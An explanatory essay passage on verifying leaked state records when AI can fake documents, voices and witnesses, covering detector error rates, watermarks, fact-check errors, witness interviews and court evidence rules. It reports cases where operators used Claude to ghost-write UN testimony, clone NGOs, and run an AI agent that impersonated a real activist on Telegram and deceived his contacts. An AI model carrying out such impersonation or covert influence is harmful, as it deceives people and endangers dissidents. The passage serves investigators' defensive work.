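Image models have also become much better at text. In *TextFake*, OpenAI's GPT Image 2 correctly reproduced 70% of the names, amounts and other key details it was asked to include, as measured by text-recognition software. Alibaba's Qwen-Image 2 reproduced 42%. GPT Image 2's fakes were also harder to detect: GPT-5.4 was right about 68% of the time on the GPT Image 2 set, compared with 89% on the Qwen set. A forger who needs an exact file number still can't rely on a model that gets three details in ten wrong, though the text-recognition software may have caused some of those errors.

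Specialised detectors struggle with these newer images too. In *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested four detectors that had scored above 90% on older image collections. The detectors' accuracy on images from GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2 ranged from 57% to 83%. On documents, tables and web pages from GPT Image 2, GAPL caught only 42% of the fakes, although it had caught 76% in *TextFake*. Another detector caught 86% but, judging by its accuracy, also flagged about one in five real pages.

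The same researchers built a detector that examines letter edges and table lines as well as texture. It caught 81% of those fakes and wrongly flagged about 5% of the real pages. This is an improvement, but they had trained the detector on other images from the same two generators, and an investigator seldom knows which generator a forger used.

### Testing the words instead of the picture

A forger may not need an image generator. If a model writes a memo and someone types it up in a word processor, the page contains no generated pixels for an image detector to find, and only the wording could reveal that the memo was generated.

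Many text detectors use a language model to measure how predictable each word is from the words before it. Generative models tend to produce likely words, so these detectors treat very predictable writing as probably machine-made. Other detectors are trained on examples of human and machine prose to distinguish between them.

Official prose is deliberately predictable. An arrest order repeats the same formula hundreds of times with a different name, and the Xinjiang files are full of stock phrases. In 2023 some detectors attributed the United States Constitution to AI, probably because it appeared so often in language models' training data that they could predict almost every word.

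In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford University ran seven detectors on 91 English-exam essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly attributed about 61% of the essays to AI, but they made few such mistakes with essays by American schoolchildren. Detectors have improved since, and exam essays differ from military orders. But the probable cause of these errors, a narrow range of words and phrases, is common in official documents too.

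Translation can make a detector's result meaningless. If a newsroom machine-translates an Arabic order and a critic runs the English version through a detector, the result mostly reflects the translation software. A human translator also replaces the word choices that the detector measures. Investigators therefore have to test the original, and they may find no published error rate for official prose in that language.

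Even a correct alarm may not point to forgery, since officials now draft with AI too.

In an authorship test, an analyst compares a text with a particular person's known writing to judge whether that person wrote it. The analyst counts features that writers seldom control, such as how often they use common words like "but" and "of". In 2013 this kind of test helped identify J. K. Rowling as the writer of a crime novel published under another name.

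A leaked order is harder to attribute by style than a novel with one author and many thousands of words, because the order may have only 200 words, half of them from a template and the rest written by an aide. Comparing style works better for long speeches, such as Chen Quanguo's in the Xinjiang Police Files. An analyst could compare that speech with Chen's others, but speechwriters may have drafted those, and officials usually edit a speech before publishing it. A model trained on the published speeches could also imitate their style.

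### A watermark on a genuine memo

Some companies make their models leave a hidden signal, or watermark, in the output. In an image, the watermark is a slight pattern in the pixels, which the company's software can find later. Unlike content credentials, which sit in a file's metadata, a watermark can survive a screenshot. Companies can also mark text by slightly shifting the model's choice of words, but rewriting or translating the text weakens the signal.

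A watermark can reveal fakes that detectors miss. In late November 2026, pictures spread that appeared to show President Donald Trump kissing a woman on a golf course. Novak (2026), in *That’s Not Natalie Harp With President Trump. But Is It AI?*, reports that the detector ZeroGPT rated them "93% real" even though they carried a watermark from OpenAI's tools. A missing watermark is weak evidence that a picture is real, because many models don't add one.

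A watermark shows that a particular company's tool processed the image, but not that the tool invented what the image depicts. Fact-checkers learned this when the Chicago office of Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), part of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), was the source of a November memo about iPhones.

On 18 November, Lead Stories' *FAKE AI-Generated Image Shows Homeland Security Investigations Memo* (2026) said that the memo "was not an authentic document", based on OpenAI's watermark and the results of three other tools. Of those three, Sightengine gave a 98% likelihood that the image contained AI-generated content, and ZeroGPT gave a 1% probability that it was authentic.

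The memo was authentic, because HSI had sent it, but its claims about iPhones were false. *ICE Spreads Misinformation About Securing Your iPhone* (Hurowitz, Mazurov and Loftus, 2026) reported the next day that an ICE spokesperson had verified the memo. Staff in at least three other HSI offices also described receiving memos with almost identical wording. The spokesperson said the notice "was not accurate and was subsequently corrected", according to Tech Times UK's *ICE Reportedly Warned Its Own Staff That Apple Was Spying on Them* (2026), which pointed out the conflict with the fact-check.

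A Snopes fact-check, republished as La Vie Zine's *Did Chicago HSI send inaccurate warning about Apple's 'Live Listen' feature?* (2026), explains how both accounts could be right. Snopes traced the image to a Facebook post of 15 November, two days before the post that Lead Stories examined. It found no sign of AI in the earlier picture, which had the same wording but wider borders, less bold type and more detail at the bottom. Someone had apparently put a picture of a real memo through an AI tool, perhaps to make it easier to read.

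AI had probably processed the picture, as the four tools indicated, but it was a mistake to conclude that the document was fake. Lead Stories published its fact-check before the Department of Homeland Security replied. In this case the agency confirmed the memo within days, but a government hiding a crime could have withheld confirmation and quoted the fact-check.

### Why investigators shouldn't redact with AI

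A photograph posted by the American congressman Ro Khanna caused similar confusion later that month. It showed him watching football with his father. Viewers noticed garbled lettering and distorted family pictures in the background, according to Political Wire's *Ro Khanna’s Game-Day Photo Raises AI Questions* (2026). Marsden reports in *Ro Khanna Admits Using AI on Football Photo After Community Note* that users of X then attached a note saying that OpenAI's own verification tool had confirmed the image was "AI-generated".

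Khanna replied that he had used AI to blur family photographs for privacy, and posted a second version with those photographs blocked out instead. Lead Stories' *AI Watermark in Ro Khanna Football Photo Was Caused by Privacy Blurring* (2026) found OpenAI's watermark in the first version but not in the second. Another detector rated the second version as unlikely to be AI-generated. The explanation is Khanna's own, and a missing watermark can't prove it, but the second version makes it very believable.

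People who handle leaks also have to hide details such as a source's name or a number that identifies one copy. If they use an image model to do it, a genuine order may come out with a watermark that critics can cite as proof of forgery. The model may also change other parts of the page. Vinogradov found that edits spilled outside the selected area, damaging nearby text and altering the texture of the whole document. Such damage could leave a leaked order with the wrong date.

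A plain opaque box avoids both problems, as long as the hidden text is gone from the published file. Investigators should put the box on a copy and keep the original untouched, so that they can show the original to a judge or an independent expert if someone finds a watermark in a version circulating online. They should also ask the source whether anyone used an app to sharpen or clean up the picture, because the source may not think of that as using AI.

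### Using a detector result properly

In 2025, WITNESS published TRIED (Truly Innovative and Effective AI Detection), a set of criteria for judging how well detectors work for people outside a laboratory. The criteria cover whether a tool can handle the poor-quality files these people have, explains its results, treats different languages and groups fairly, and is available to those who need it.

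The compression and moiré results are discouraging for poor-quality files. *TextFake* found that two of three detectors did somewhat better on non-Latin scripts than on Latin ones, and the third did about the same. But only 250 of its 20,000 images were in Persian and none was in Uyghur, so it gives no error rate for a Uyghur police file.

A detector that is easy to find can still be inaccurate. Novak points out that ZeroGPT, which classified the golf-course pictures as real, is among the top Google results for people trying to check an image.

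When a detector is used on a leaked document, the explanation for its result matters most. A score of 98% doesn't show an examiner what to check, and in the Iran war people used similar scores to dismiss genuine footage. A tool that marks the part of the page that led to its result is more useful. If it marks the date on an order, the examiner can enlarge the digits, compare them with others on the page and look for another copy of the order.

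Before relying on a detector, investigators should find out how often it is wrong about documents like theirs. They could take 100 pages they know are genuine, preferably from the same office, and put them through the same scanning and compression as the leak. If the detector flags 30 of them, a flag on the leaked page is weak evidence that it was generated. Investigators should publish that figure along with the detector's name and version, the threshold they used, and the results of every other detector they tried.

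## Whether witnesses and inside sources can still vouch for a record

When software can't determine whether a document is genuine, investigators often ask people who knew the office or prison it came from. Until recently, a familiar voice on the phone or a fluent statement in the right dialect was decent evidence that the source was a real person with real experience, but generative models can now produce both.

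What people can vouch for depends on what they saw. A leaker can explain which cabinet or server a document came from, when they copied it and who held it afterwards. A hash can't establish that part of its history. A former official who never saw the document may still know whether the office worked that way, and may have old colleagues who can look for the file. Survivors have seldom seen any paperwork, but they can describe a cell or recall a guard's nickname or the date of a transfer. Relatives helped similarly by recognising portraits in the Xinjiang files.

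Any of these people may have a motive to lie. A leaker may want money or revenge, and an official who has fled may hope that a dramatic story will help an asylum claim. Investigators therefore need a way to test what they are told.

### The Shakarami document

Sixteen-year-old Nika Shakarami disappeared in Tehran in September 2022 during protests over Mahsa Amini's death in custody. Her family received her body eight days later. The authorities said she had killed herself, and state media claimed she had jumped from a building.

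In April 2024 the BBC reported on a "highly confidential" document, apparently the Revolutionary Guards' own summary of a hearing on the Shakarami case. According to RFE/RL's *Secret Documents Show Iranian Forces Assaulted And Molested Teen Killed In Custody*, the document describes how members of a security team sexually assaulted Shakarami in a van and beat her with batons when she fought back. It names the men and the senior commanders who allegedly covered up her death.

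Mohammad Mazhari, a former editor at Iran's Mehr News Agency, reviews the document's irregularities in the Stimson Center's *Recent Investigations Only Make Nika Shakarami's Tragic Fate More Obscure*. The text calls the police "Naja", although the force had already changed its name to "Faraja". The BBC acknowledged this inconsistency, which is weak evidence of forgery because officials often keep using an old name out of habit.

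Hamshahri Online, a website run by Tehran's municipality, objected that the pages had no secrecy seal, date or letter number. The BBC said it had redacted the document to protect its sources. That is reasonable, but outsiders therefore can't examine the features that would best identify an official letter.

ISD's *Likely falsified Iranian Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps document* examined a letter that seemed to show the Guards organising a pro-Palestinian protest. Unlike confirmed letters from the Guards, it had English numerals, a signature in the wrong position and grammatical errors. By contrast, the main error that critics found in the text of the Shakarami document was one outdated name.

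The BBC's best evidence came from a former Iranian security officer, who checked the document with contacts in the Guards' archive. He used a code that the authorities issue each day to senior intelligence officers. An insider also identified an officer who appears in the document only as "Naeem 16", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Leaked document details how Iranian protester was molested, killed*.

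Asking the archive is a much better test than judging the layout, because a forger outside the Guards could not have put a matching file there. But RFE/RL points out that it's unclear how a former officer still had access to codes that change daily. A serving friend may have supplied one, or the officer may not have fully retired. It is also far easier for an archivist to confirm over the phone that a file exists than to confirm that every sentence in a copy matches it. The BBC did not name the officer, so readers can't question him and have to trust the BBC's judgement of him.

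Shakarami's mother told RFE/RL's Persian service that the forensic certificate gave the cause of death as multiple blows to the head from a hard object. That cause fits the document's account of a beating and is hard to reconcile with suicide. It is weaker evidence that the Guards wrote the document, because an earlier forensic report had already leaked and a forger could have used it.

The Guards did not answer the BBC's questions. RFE/RL reported that Iran's judiciary called the report "fake, incorrect, and error-ridden" and charged several journalists and activists who had shared it. The judiciary did not address any of the alleged errors, according to Al Bawaba's *Leaked IRGC report reveals the killing of Iranian teen by the police* (2024). The charges give anyone who could confirm the document a strong reason to keep quiet. They don't show whether it is genuine, since a government might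 prosecute people for sharing a real leak or a fake one.

UN investigators have also had little success getting answers from Iran. The UN Human Rights Council's *Consolidated findings of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2025) reports that Iran answered five of the mission's 36 requests for information, without supplying the court or medical records behind its replies. The mission interviewed 287 people, some of them remotely. It found that security forces had killed children during the protests, and that some of the children had injuries consistent with severe beatings or baton blows to the head. These findings make the document's account of what happened in the van more plausible, but they don't confirm it.

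The archive check is stronger evidence that the document is authentic than its form alone. A second former officer would add a lot of support, provided the BBC found this person separately and did not reveal what the first had said.

### Speeches for the UN

A former officer who checks a file at least has a past that others can investigate. But a government can also supply its own witnesses and organisations to vouch for them. In September 2026 Anthropic described such an attempt, which it labels GTG-84002 and links with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

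One operator used Claude to maintain an AI persona named "Deadshot". In hundreds of sessions, a master file gave the persona the same mission of dismantling the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement, worldwide. The file listed senior UAE officials as the intended readers of the work. Part of the operation concerned Sudan, where the army has been fighting the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces since 2023. The UAE denies accusations by UN experts and others that it has supported the paramilitaries, according to Al-Monitor's *Anthropic says UAE-linked AI op targeted UN experts over Sudan* (2026).

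The operator ghost-wrote complete testimony for two named people to deliver at the 62nd session of the UN Human Rights Council. The operator borrowed the identity of a real Sudanese human rights organisation to make the two look like independent local witnesses. Instructions ensured that neither speech mentioned the UAE. The operator also created a front NGO that copied the identity of a real Swiss organisation, and used it to publish human rights reports that the state had written.

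The campaign also included about 300 fake influencer accounts. The operator compiled personal files on journalists and 18 members of the European Parliament, and dossiers on UN special rapporteurs who had criticised the UAE's conduct in Sudan.

Anthropic could not confirm that anyone delivered the testimony or that the dossiers reached their intended readers. It could see what the operator asked Claude to write, so it is a good source on the drafting and a weaker one on what happened next. *Anthropic flags UAE-linked misuse of AI targeting the Muslim Brotherhood* (Sergie, 2026) also covers the case but relies on Anthropic's account, so it isn't independent confirmation.

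If the two speakers had gone to Geneva, checking their passports would not have exposed this plan, because they were real people with real names. Speeches to the Council are also short, and nobody cross-examines the speakers. A few open questions about where they lived and what they saw might have revealed more.

The cloned organisations are a bigger problem for investigators who authenticate records. An investigator might receive a leaked order, find a Swiss NGO's report that describes the same events, and hear matching testimony from a Sudanese group. One operator could have written all three, even though they appear to come from separate sources. The investigator can guard against this by contacting the real organisation through a phone number or person they knew before the report appeared.

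### An activist's double

GTG-84006, another of Anthropic's cases, went further by having the AI system hold live conversations. Anthropic links the operation to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group, and its political front, the National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI). At least four of the people involved worked for the NCRI's official media.

The operators had a shared AI agent clone a real activist's personal Telegram account. They directed Claude to read about 8,400 of his posts to copy his writing style, and told the agent in Persian that it was now the activist. It then held political conversations with his contacts, who, to Anthropic's knowledge, did not know an AI system was involved. The impersonation accounts also sent an invented news headline to more than 30 contacts at once.

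The operators analysed about 52,000 messages from these conversations to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. They also scraped more than 500 social media channels and sorted people inside the country by city, age, occupation, politics and arrest history. A contact who trusted the fake activist could have revealed things that would be dangerous if Iran's security services obtained the files.

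The case shows that familiar phrasing in a chat is poor evidence of who is typing. It doesn't show how well the imitation would survive a careful test, because the contacts had no particular reason to be suspicious and Anthropic doesn't say how many noticed something odd. The activist was also unusually easy to copy, with 8,400 published posts. A prison clerk probably hasn't published that much, but a security service that arrests the clerk can take the phone, read years of private messages and continue the conversation in the same style.

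The NCRI also publishes leaked state records. In early 2026 it said it would give UN investigators files describing how Iranian commanders could authorise live fire on crowds, The Jerusalem Post reported. There is no evidence that those files are forged, and Anthropic did not accuse the operation of forging official documents. Investigators still have good reason to find out who obtained the files and contact that person without going through the NCRI.

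Local knowledge has also become easier to fake. In a third case, an operator aligned with the Chinese government spoke no Arabic but tried to recruit people in Syria to report on Uyghur fighters. Claude drafted messages in the regional dialect and translated the replies in real time. The operator also had it check the dialect and military terms in the role of an Arabic-speaking expert. Claude declined several requests for covert interrogation. Slang and inside jokes convinced many people that Mubarak Ardol's leaked recording was real, but they would be weaker evidence in a text conversation now.

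### Faces and voices on a call

Asking an anonymous contact to appear on video used to rule out most impostors. In June 2026 the security firm JUMPSEC used publicly available personal data to make live video and audio doubles of executives who had agreed to take part. *Project Havoc* (2026) describes the results as advanced and believable. JUMPSEC has a commercial interest in alarming its customers, and forgers have plenty of video of executives to work from. Even so, the test shows that a live, responsive face is no longer good proof of identity.

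Deepfakes of live video will probably improve. Siwei Lyu, who studies deepfakes at the University at Buffalo, wrote in Fortune (2025) that he expected software to synthesise entire video-call participants in real time. He thinks the defence will have to shift from human judgement to signed media and forensic tools. That may suit a bank that can issue devices to its customers, but an investigator speaking to a deserter on a borrowed phone can't expect signed video, and detectors often do badly on compressed files.

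Voices are especially hard for strangers to judge. GIJN reported that in 2023, four of the six high-impact cases that a group of deepfake specialists chose to investigate in depth were audio fakes. You often need to know how a person talks to notice that something is wrong, according to shirin anlen of WITNESS. A cousin or former colleague of the speaker may therefore be a better judge than a forensic analyst, if the investigator can ask them without revealing the source.

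Impostors can pose as the investigator too. *Dealing with Deepfakes (1/3)* (Reporters Without Borders, 2026) reports that deepfakes targeted at least 100 journalists in 27 countries between December 2023 and December 2025. Some of these deepfakes used a familiar face to scam people. A security service could use the same method to pose as a trusted reporter and ask a leaker for more files. The source therefore needs a way to check the journalist's identity, such as a question agreed at an earlier meeting. The question won't help if the answer is in old messages and the police have the phone.

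### Meeting in person, or sending someone

The Institute for International Criminal Investigations, which trains investigators, recommends interviewing people in person whenever possible. Its August 2021 guidelines strongly discourage remote interviews with insiders, people in unsafe places, witnesses to traumatic crimes and anyone critically important to a case. The guidelines' main reasons were safety, trauma and the quality of the evidence. The risk of live impersonation is another reason to meet in person.

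Many of the people most likely to know about a leaked state record can't travel to meet investigators. A serving officer may need permission to leave the country, and a refugee without a passport may be unable to cross a border. Someone who does get out may be followed to the meeting. Investigators often can't go to them either, because governments refuse entry or fighting makes travel too dangerous, as Just Security's *International Human Rights Fact-Finding in Hostile Environments* explains.

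IICI often recommends waiting until an in-person meeting is possible, or finding the information elsewhere. Waiting protects witnesses, but memories fade and some witnesses die. If a remote interview is necessary, IICI requires a good-quality video call, an experienced interviewer, a full risk assessment, and reliable people on the ground whom the investigators have vetted.

Those local intermediaries can solve much of the identity problem, because someone who has known a family for years can sit beside the witness during the call and confirm who is speaking. But this also puts the intermediary in danger, and they might betray the witness, coach them or work for the government. IICI therefore wants the interviewer to assess and brief any intermediary personally, and warns against relying on strangers. Small organisations may lack the resources to do this, and if they use an intermediary they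 haven't vetted, that person's confirmation may be little more reliable than the caller's own claim.

Requiring witnesses to show an identity card would exclude many real refugees, who may have fled without papers. It would also do little to stop the most dangerous impostors, because a hostile government can issue an agent a genuine card in any name. Investigators can instead ask former neighbours, teachers or fellow prisoners to confirm who a witness is, but each person they ask may then know that the witness is talking to investigators.

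### Questions that only a real witness can answer

A good interviewer starts with open questions, such as "What happened after you arrived?", because a question like "Did a guard with a scar take you to cell 14?" gives away the answer. The interviewer should also hear the whole account before showing the witness a leaked document, because people can sincerely mistake what they have just read for their own memory.

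Open questions take longer and may make a survivor relive more of what happened. People also tire sooner on a video call, so IICI recommends extra breaks. A generative model can also answer open questions fluently, so the interviewer needs to draw out details that someone can check.

Interviewing witnesses separately lets investigators see whether their accounts agree independently. If two former prisoners who have never met describe the same broken stair, their accounts support each other and any record that mentions the stair. But survivors in exile often know each other and have discussed their experiences for years, so identical phrases don't necessarily mean that they invented the story. Separating witnesses can also take away a frightened person's main source of comfort, but a witness can bring a support person who wasn't at the prison.

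Withheld details provide the strongest test. Suppose an unpublished register places a prisoner in one of 20 cells. A real survivor might remember the cell number 60% of the time, whereas an impostor who has to guess would be right 5% of the time. The survivor is then 12 times as likely to answer correctly, but the impostor is only about 2.4 times as likely to answer wrongly (95% against 40%), so investigators shouldn't reject someone over one mistake. Shakarami's mother, for example, first said she had last spoken to her daughter on 19 September, then corrected the date to the 20th.

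A correct answer also supports the register, because an outsider forging it would have had to guess the prisoner's cell number. This works only if the witness has never seen the register and nobody has leaked the number. Withheld details like this protect much better against outside forgers than against the government that ran the prison, which already knows the number and could give it to a false witness along with a forged register.

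Readers can't check details that a report withholds. The UN mission on Iran withheld names, dates and places when publishing them might have exposed victims or their families to reprisals. Withholding such details also stops an impostor from learning the right answers to an investigator's questions. An investigator can record the details in a file and have an independent party timestamp the file's hash before the interview. This keeps the details secret and would later prove that the investigator had not changed them to fit the witness's answers.

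All these precautions favour people with good internet connections, private rooms and time. IICI notes that poor, rural, older and disabled witnesses may have less access to the technology, and that people in refugee camps may have nowhere private to talk. If investigators respond to AI impersonation by demanding longer and clearer video calls, they will lose more of these witnesses.

### Help with wording

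A statement can be true even if a model helped to write it. A Sudanese farmer who saw soldiers burn a village might use a chatbot to put an account of the events in order and translate it into English. Lawyers and human rights workers have long given the same kind of help. The farmer is still the source of the facts, whereas in GTG-84002 the operator composed whole speeches to serve a political plan and then assigned them to speakers.

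Some testimony is only partly genuine. A real survivor might agree to read a speech that someone else wrote, and parts of it might be true. A model asked only to tidy a statement can also change its meaning, for example by turning "I think it was a Tuesday" into "on Tuesday" or adding a unit's name to a vague memory of uniforms. If the leaked record gives a different day, the edit can make an honest witness look like a liar.

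Investigators can deal with both problems by asking the witness to tell the story again without the text. Someone who was there can usually describe what happened before and after the events in the statement, and admit what they don't know. The investigator should keep the first account in the witness's own language, save each later draft, and note who or what changed it. The witness should then hear the final version read back in that language and correct it.

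A recording best preserves the first account, but it also preserves the witness's voice, which a security service could recognise or clone. IICI warns that storing sensitive evidence online is likely to create unmanageable risks. For some witnesses, handwritten notes that an interviewer carries out of the country may be safer, though they will be easier to dispute later.

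## Who has to prove that a record is genuine

How much proof a leaked record needs depends on how it will be used. A newspaper can publish once its editors are satisfied, but a criminal court, which can imprison someone for life, should demand much more. Courts and inquiries also differ on who must prove that a record is genuine, which matters a great deal when a government simply calls it fake.

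A court first decides whether to admit a document, meaning whether the judges or jurors may consider it at all. At the end of the trial, it decides whether all the evidence together proves the charge. The test for admission is usually much lower, so a court can admit a leaked order and then give it no weight.

UN inquiries have no formal rules for admitting evidence. They generally report a violation if they have "reasonable grounds to believe" it happened, which means the information would satisfy an ordinarily prudent person. The International Criminal Court (ICC) uses the same phrase for issuing an arrest warrant, but it convicts only if prosecutors prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. An inquiry can therefore rely on a leaked register that agrees with 40 interviews even if nobody knows who copied it, but a prosecutor may have to find out who did to use it in court.

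### How the ICC treats a leak

The Rome Statute, the ICC's founding treaty, doesn't explicitly require a document to be authentic before judges admit it. Instead, as Freeman explains, judges consider relevance, probative value and prejudice under Article 69(4). A document is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case more or less likely. Its probative value is how much it helps to settle a disputed point. Prejudice is the harm it could do to a fair trial, and judges exclude the document if this harm outweighs its probative value. They consider authenticity as part of relevance, because a forged order is no evidence of what the general ordered.

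Judges look at the document's contents, its author's role in the events and its chain of custody from creation to the courtroom. A leaked copy has a weak chain of custody, but that alone needn't exclude it. The judges can rule on a document when a party offers it or wait until the final judgment, when they can compare it with all the other evidence. Freeman writes that they have more commonly waited. The ICC has no jury, and professional judges are supposed to be able to disregard an unreliable document they have already read.

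Waiting until the end of a trial to rule on authenticity helps anyone relying on a leak, because a witness who can support the document may not testify for months. It is harder on defendants, who don't know which documents they need to answer. ICC judges have disagreed about when to decide. In the case of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, they said they could exclude a document with no apparent reliability at the outset or assess it at the end. In the case of Germain Katanga, another Congolese commander, different judges refused to admit any document unless the party offering it could show at that point that it was authentic.

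Lawyers can sometimes make use of a leaked document even when a court excludes it. In 2015, the Special Tribunal for Lebanon refused to admit two WikiLeaks cables but let the defence question a witness about them. Freeman thinks the judges would probably have admitted the cables if the witness had been able to authenticate them.

Hacked files also raise the question of whether a court should use stolen evidence. Article 69(7) excludes evidence obtained by violating human rights, including the right to privacy, but only if the violation casts substantial doubt on the evidence or admitting it would seriously damage the proceedings. In Lubanga's case, Congolese officers had searched a house unlawfully while an ICC investigator was present. The judges declined to exclude what the officers found because the violation was not especially grave, the house was not Lubanga's, and the investigator had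 no control over the officers.

Freeman sees a strong argument that the exclusion applies only when prosecutors or people acting for them break the rules. If so, investigators can accept files from a hacker but would be unwise to ask for more.

A government can also intervene under Article 72 if it thinks that disclosing a document would harm its national security. If it had already called the document a forgery, it would have to explain how a forgery could reveal its secrets.

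### American and English starting points

American federal courts set a low bar for authentication. Under Rule 901(a), the party offering an item needs only enough evidence to support a finding that it is genuine, according to the *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026). Judge Jesse Furman chairs the committee, which proposes changes to the federal rules.

A judge who thinks there is a 40% chance that a leaked order is genuine should still let the jury see it if a reasonable juror could think it more likely genuine than not. Testimony from the person who copied the order would normally be enough to meet this standard.

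English civil courts presume that documents are authentic. A party is deemed to accept that a document disclosed by the other side is genuine unless it serves a notice asking for proof (Hopkins and Carvalho, 2026, *Authenticity of disclosed documents and AI*). The deadline is seven days after disclosure or the last date for witness statements, whichever is later. Australia's Federal Court has a similar rule with a 14-day limit, and Singapore's international commercial court allows 28 days.

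The presumption that documents are genuine saves parties from proving thousands of ordinary letters and invoices one by one. It is much less useful for a leaked state record, because a government sued over a massacre could end the presumption by serving a notice, and under the English rule it wouldn't have to give a reason. The other side would then need credible evidence that the record was genuine.

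### The Caesar photographs

The Caesar photographs, which a Syrian military police photographer smuggled out in 2013, reached a criminal court without the photographer. Caesar, as he is known, took pictures of accidents and crime scenes before the war. From 2011 he and his colleagues photographed the bodies of detainees at military hospitals in Damascus. Numbers on or beside the bodies identified the prisoner and the security branch that had held them. Caesar copied the pictures onto memory sticks, and a friend helped him get them out.

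In January 2014 three former international prosecutors interviewed Caesar and found him credible. Forensic specialists working with them examined some of the pictures and found signs of starvation, beating and strangulation. Qatar, which supported Assad's opponents, had paid for the work through a London law firm, giving the Syrian government an easy objection. Syria's justice ministry said the pictures showed unidentified people, including foreign fighters and victims of armed groups. A year later, Assad told the magazine *Foreign Affairs* that nobody knew who had taken them.

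Later checks did not depend on Qatar. The FBI examined a sample and found no sign of manipulation. Human Rights Watch spent nine months on the files and published its results in December 2015. It used satellite images to match a courtyard in the pictures to a military hospital in Damascus, and spoke to relatives and friends of 27 of the dead.

Human Rights Watch also corrected the 2014 team's exaggerated estimate that the pictures showed about 11,000 dead detainees. It counted at least 6,786. Almost half of the 53,275 photographs showed dead soldiers or the scenes of attacks. The pictures could be authentic even though the first description of them was wrong.

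By the time Anwar Raslan, the former intelligence officer, went on trial in Koblenz, German prosecutors had high-resolution copies of the pictures with metadata. Markus Rothschild, a forensic pathologist at the University of Cologne, had analysed about 27,000 of them, and in November 2020 he described to the judges the injuries and starvation they showed. Caesar did not testify, but Garance Le Caisne, a French journalist who had interviewed him for a book, told the court what he had said to her.

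An American judge would probably have excluded much of Le Caisne's account as hearsay, because the defence couldn't question Caesar about it. German judges can hear such an account and decide how much weight to give it. This protected Caesar, but it meant Raslan's lawyers couldn't ask him how he had copied the files or who had held them next. That disadvantage is easier to accept because the photographs mainly helped show that detainees were dying in large numbers across the prison system, which prosecutors had to prove for a charge of crimes against humanity. Evidence of what Raslan himself had done came largely from survivors, former insiders and documents.

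### Whether the old rules are enough

Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University, has argued since 2020 that American courts can already deal with deepfakes. Starling Lab's *This Isn’t Our First Rodeo* (2026), which summarises a talk she gave at Stanford, points out that judges faced double-exposed photographs in the 1860s and edited digital ones much later. Lawyers can challenge an item's provenance, custody or integrity, and judges can stop witnesses from vouching for a video of a scene they never saw.

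Vazquez Llorente describes one of those early cases, the 1869 fraud trial of William Mumler, who sold portraits in which dead relatives appeared as ghosts. Another photographer showed how to fake such a picture by producing one of a client with the ghost of Abraham Lincoln. This did not prove that Mumler had faked his own, and he was acquitted. The case supports Pfefferkorn's point that the problem is old, but it is less reassuring about how well courts solve it.

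The best evidence for Pfefferkorn's position is a 2026 survey by the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the American federal courts. Of the 931 judges who answered, 15 had faced a challenge involving deepfakes, and only five of those thought the rules might need to change. Pfefferkorn knows of no case in which a lawyer knowingly offered a deepfake, and a lawyer who did so could be disbarred. A few people without lawyers have tried, and judges rejected their evidence under the existing rules.

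But the survey counts only the fakes that somebody challenged. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a federal case in Texas in which an informant gave the government fabricated recordings of something that never happened. Prosecutors used them to obtain an indictment and later dropped the case without giving a reason on the docket. The fabrication came out in open court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstructing justice. Nobody has shown that AI made the recordings, so the case isn't a confirmed example of a missed deepfake. But it shows that a lawyer's duty not to offer false evidence is little protection if someone has fooled the lawyer.

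Hopkins and Carvalho think that the English presumption of authenticity rested on three assumptions: most parties don't offer forgeries, a convincing forgery is expensive to make, and those who get caught face serious consequences. AI has undermined the second by making convincing forgeries cheaper, and Hopkins and Carvalho expect this lower cost to lead to more forgeries. Courts can still punish forgers, but the risk of detection may have fallen too.

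They give the example of a party who discloses board minutes supposedly written in 1998. The minutes use the right language for the period and name real people, some of whom have died. The company lost most of its other records in an office move in 2003, so there is little to compare the minutes with. Many leaked state records present the same difficulty.

English courts can still catch a determined forger. In 2024 the High Court found that Craig Wright had forged documents to support his claim to have invented Bitcoin. Wright's opponents could afford extensive forensic work, but a refugee suing a former interrogator usually can't.

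Some critics think the problem lies in who decides whether evidence is authentic. Three scholars at Florida State University argue, in an article described in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026), that the American rules assume people can tell genuine media from synthetic media, or at least recognise when they can't. Rebecca Delfino, a law professor, has proposed that judges decide authenticity instead of juries. She told Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews* that studies were beginning to show that jurors can't really detect deepfakes. Her proposal would make less difference at the ICC, where judges already decide everything, and judges may not be much better than jurors at spotting fakes by eye.

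So far, the evidence supports Pfefferkorn's view of ordinary American litigation. That evidence is a poor guide to leaked state records, because federal judges rarely see them and the most likely forger is a government, which the threat of disbarment doesn't deter.

### The American proposals

Furman's committee has drafted two rules. Rule 707 would cover acknowledged AI output, such as a facial recognition match, that a party offers without an expert. The party would have to show that the output was reliable, and would ordinarily need an expert to do so. Rule 901(c) would cover suspected deepfakes. A party who claimed that an item was fake would have to present enough evidence to support a finding that generative AI had fabricated it. The other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic.

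Neither rule is in force. In May 2026 the committee revised Rule 707 but did not send it out for public comment again. It decided that an amendment on deepfakes was not warranted for now, but kept working on a draft in case one was needed. It planned to consult technical experts in the autumn about whether either rule was necessary.

OpenAI and Meta have since warned the rulemakers about AI-generated evidence, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake Evidence* (2026). But Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

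In July 2025 Starling Lab and the Fénix Foundation, a non-profit that works on technology and international justice, met other experts in The Hague and drafted advice for international courts on AI and evidence, called "Preliminary Guiding Principles". They intended courts, investigators and lawyers to use the principles immediately, but judges don't have to follow them because no court issued them.

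### Making the challenger give grounds

Dashti's proposal to require a specific reason for a claim of forgery is the most promising of these for leaked records. American judges already do something similar. One excluded a demonstration of how easy it is to fake a text message, because the defendant had not connected it to the messages in the case. In another case, the court overturned a verdict after a defence lawyer told jurors, without basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured".

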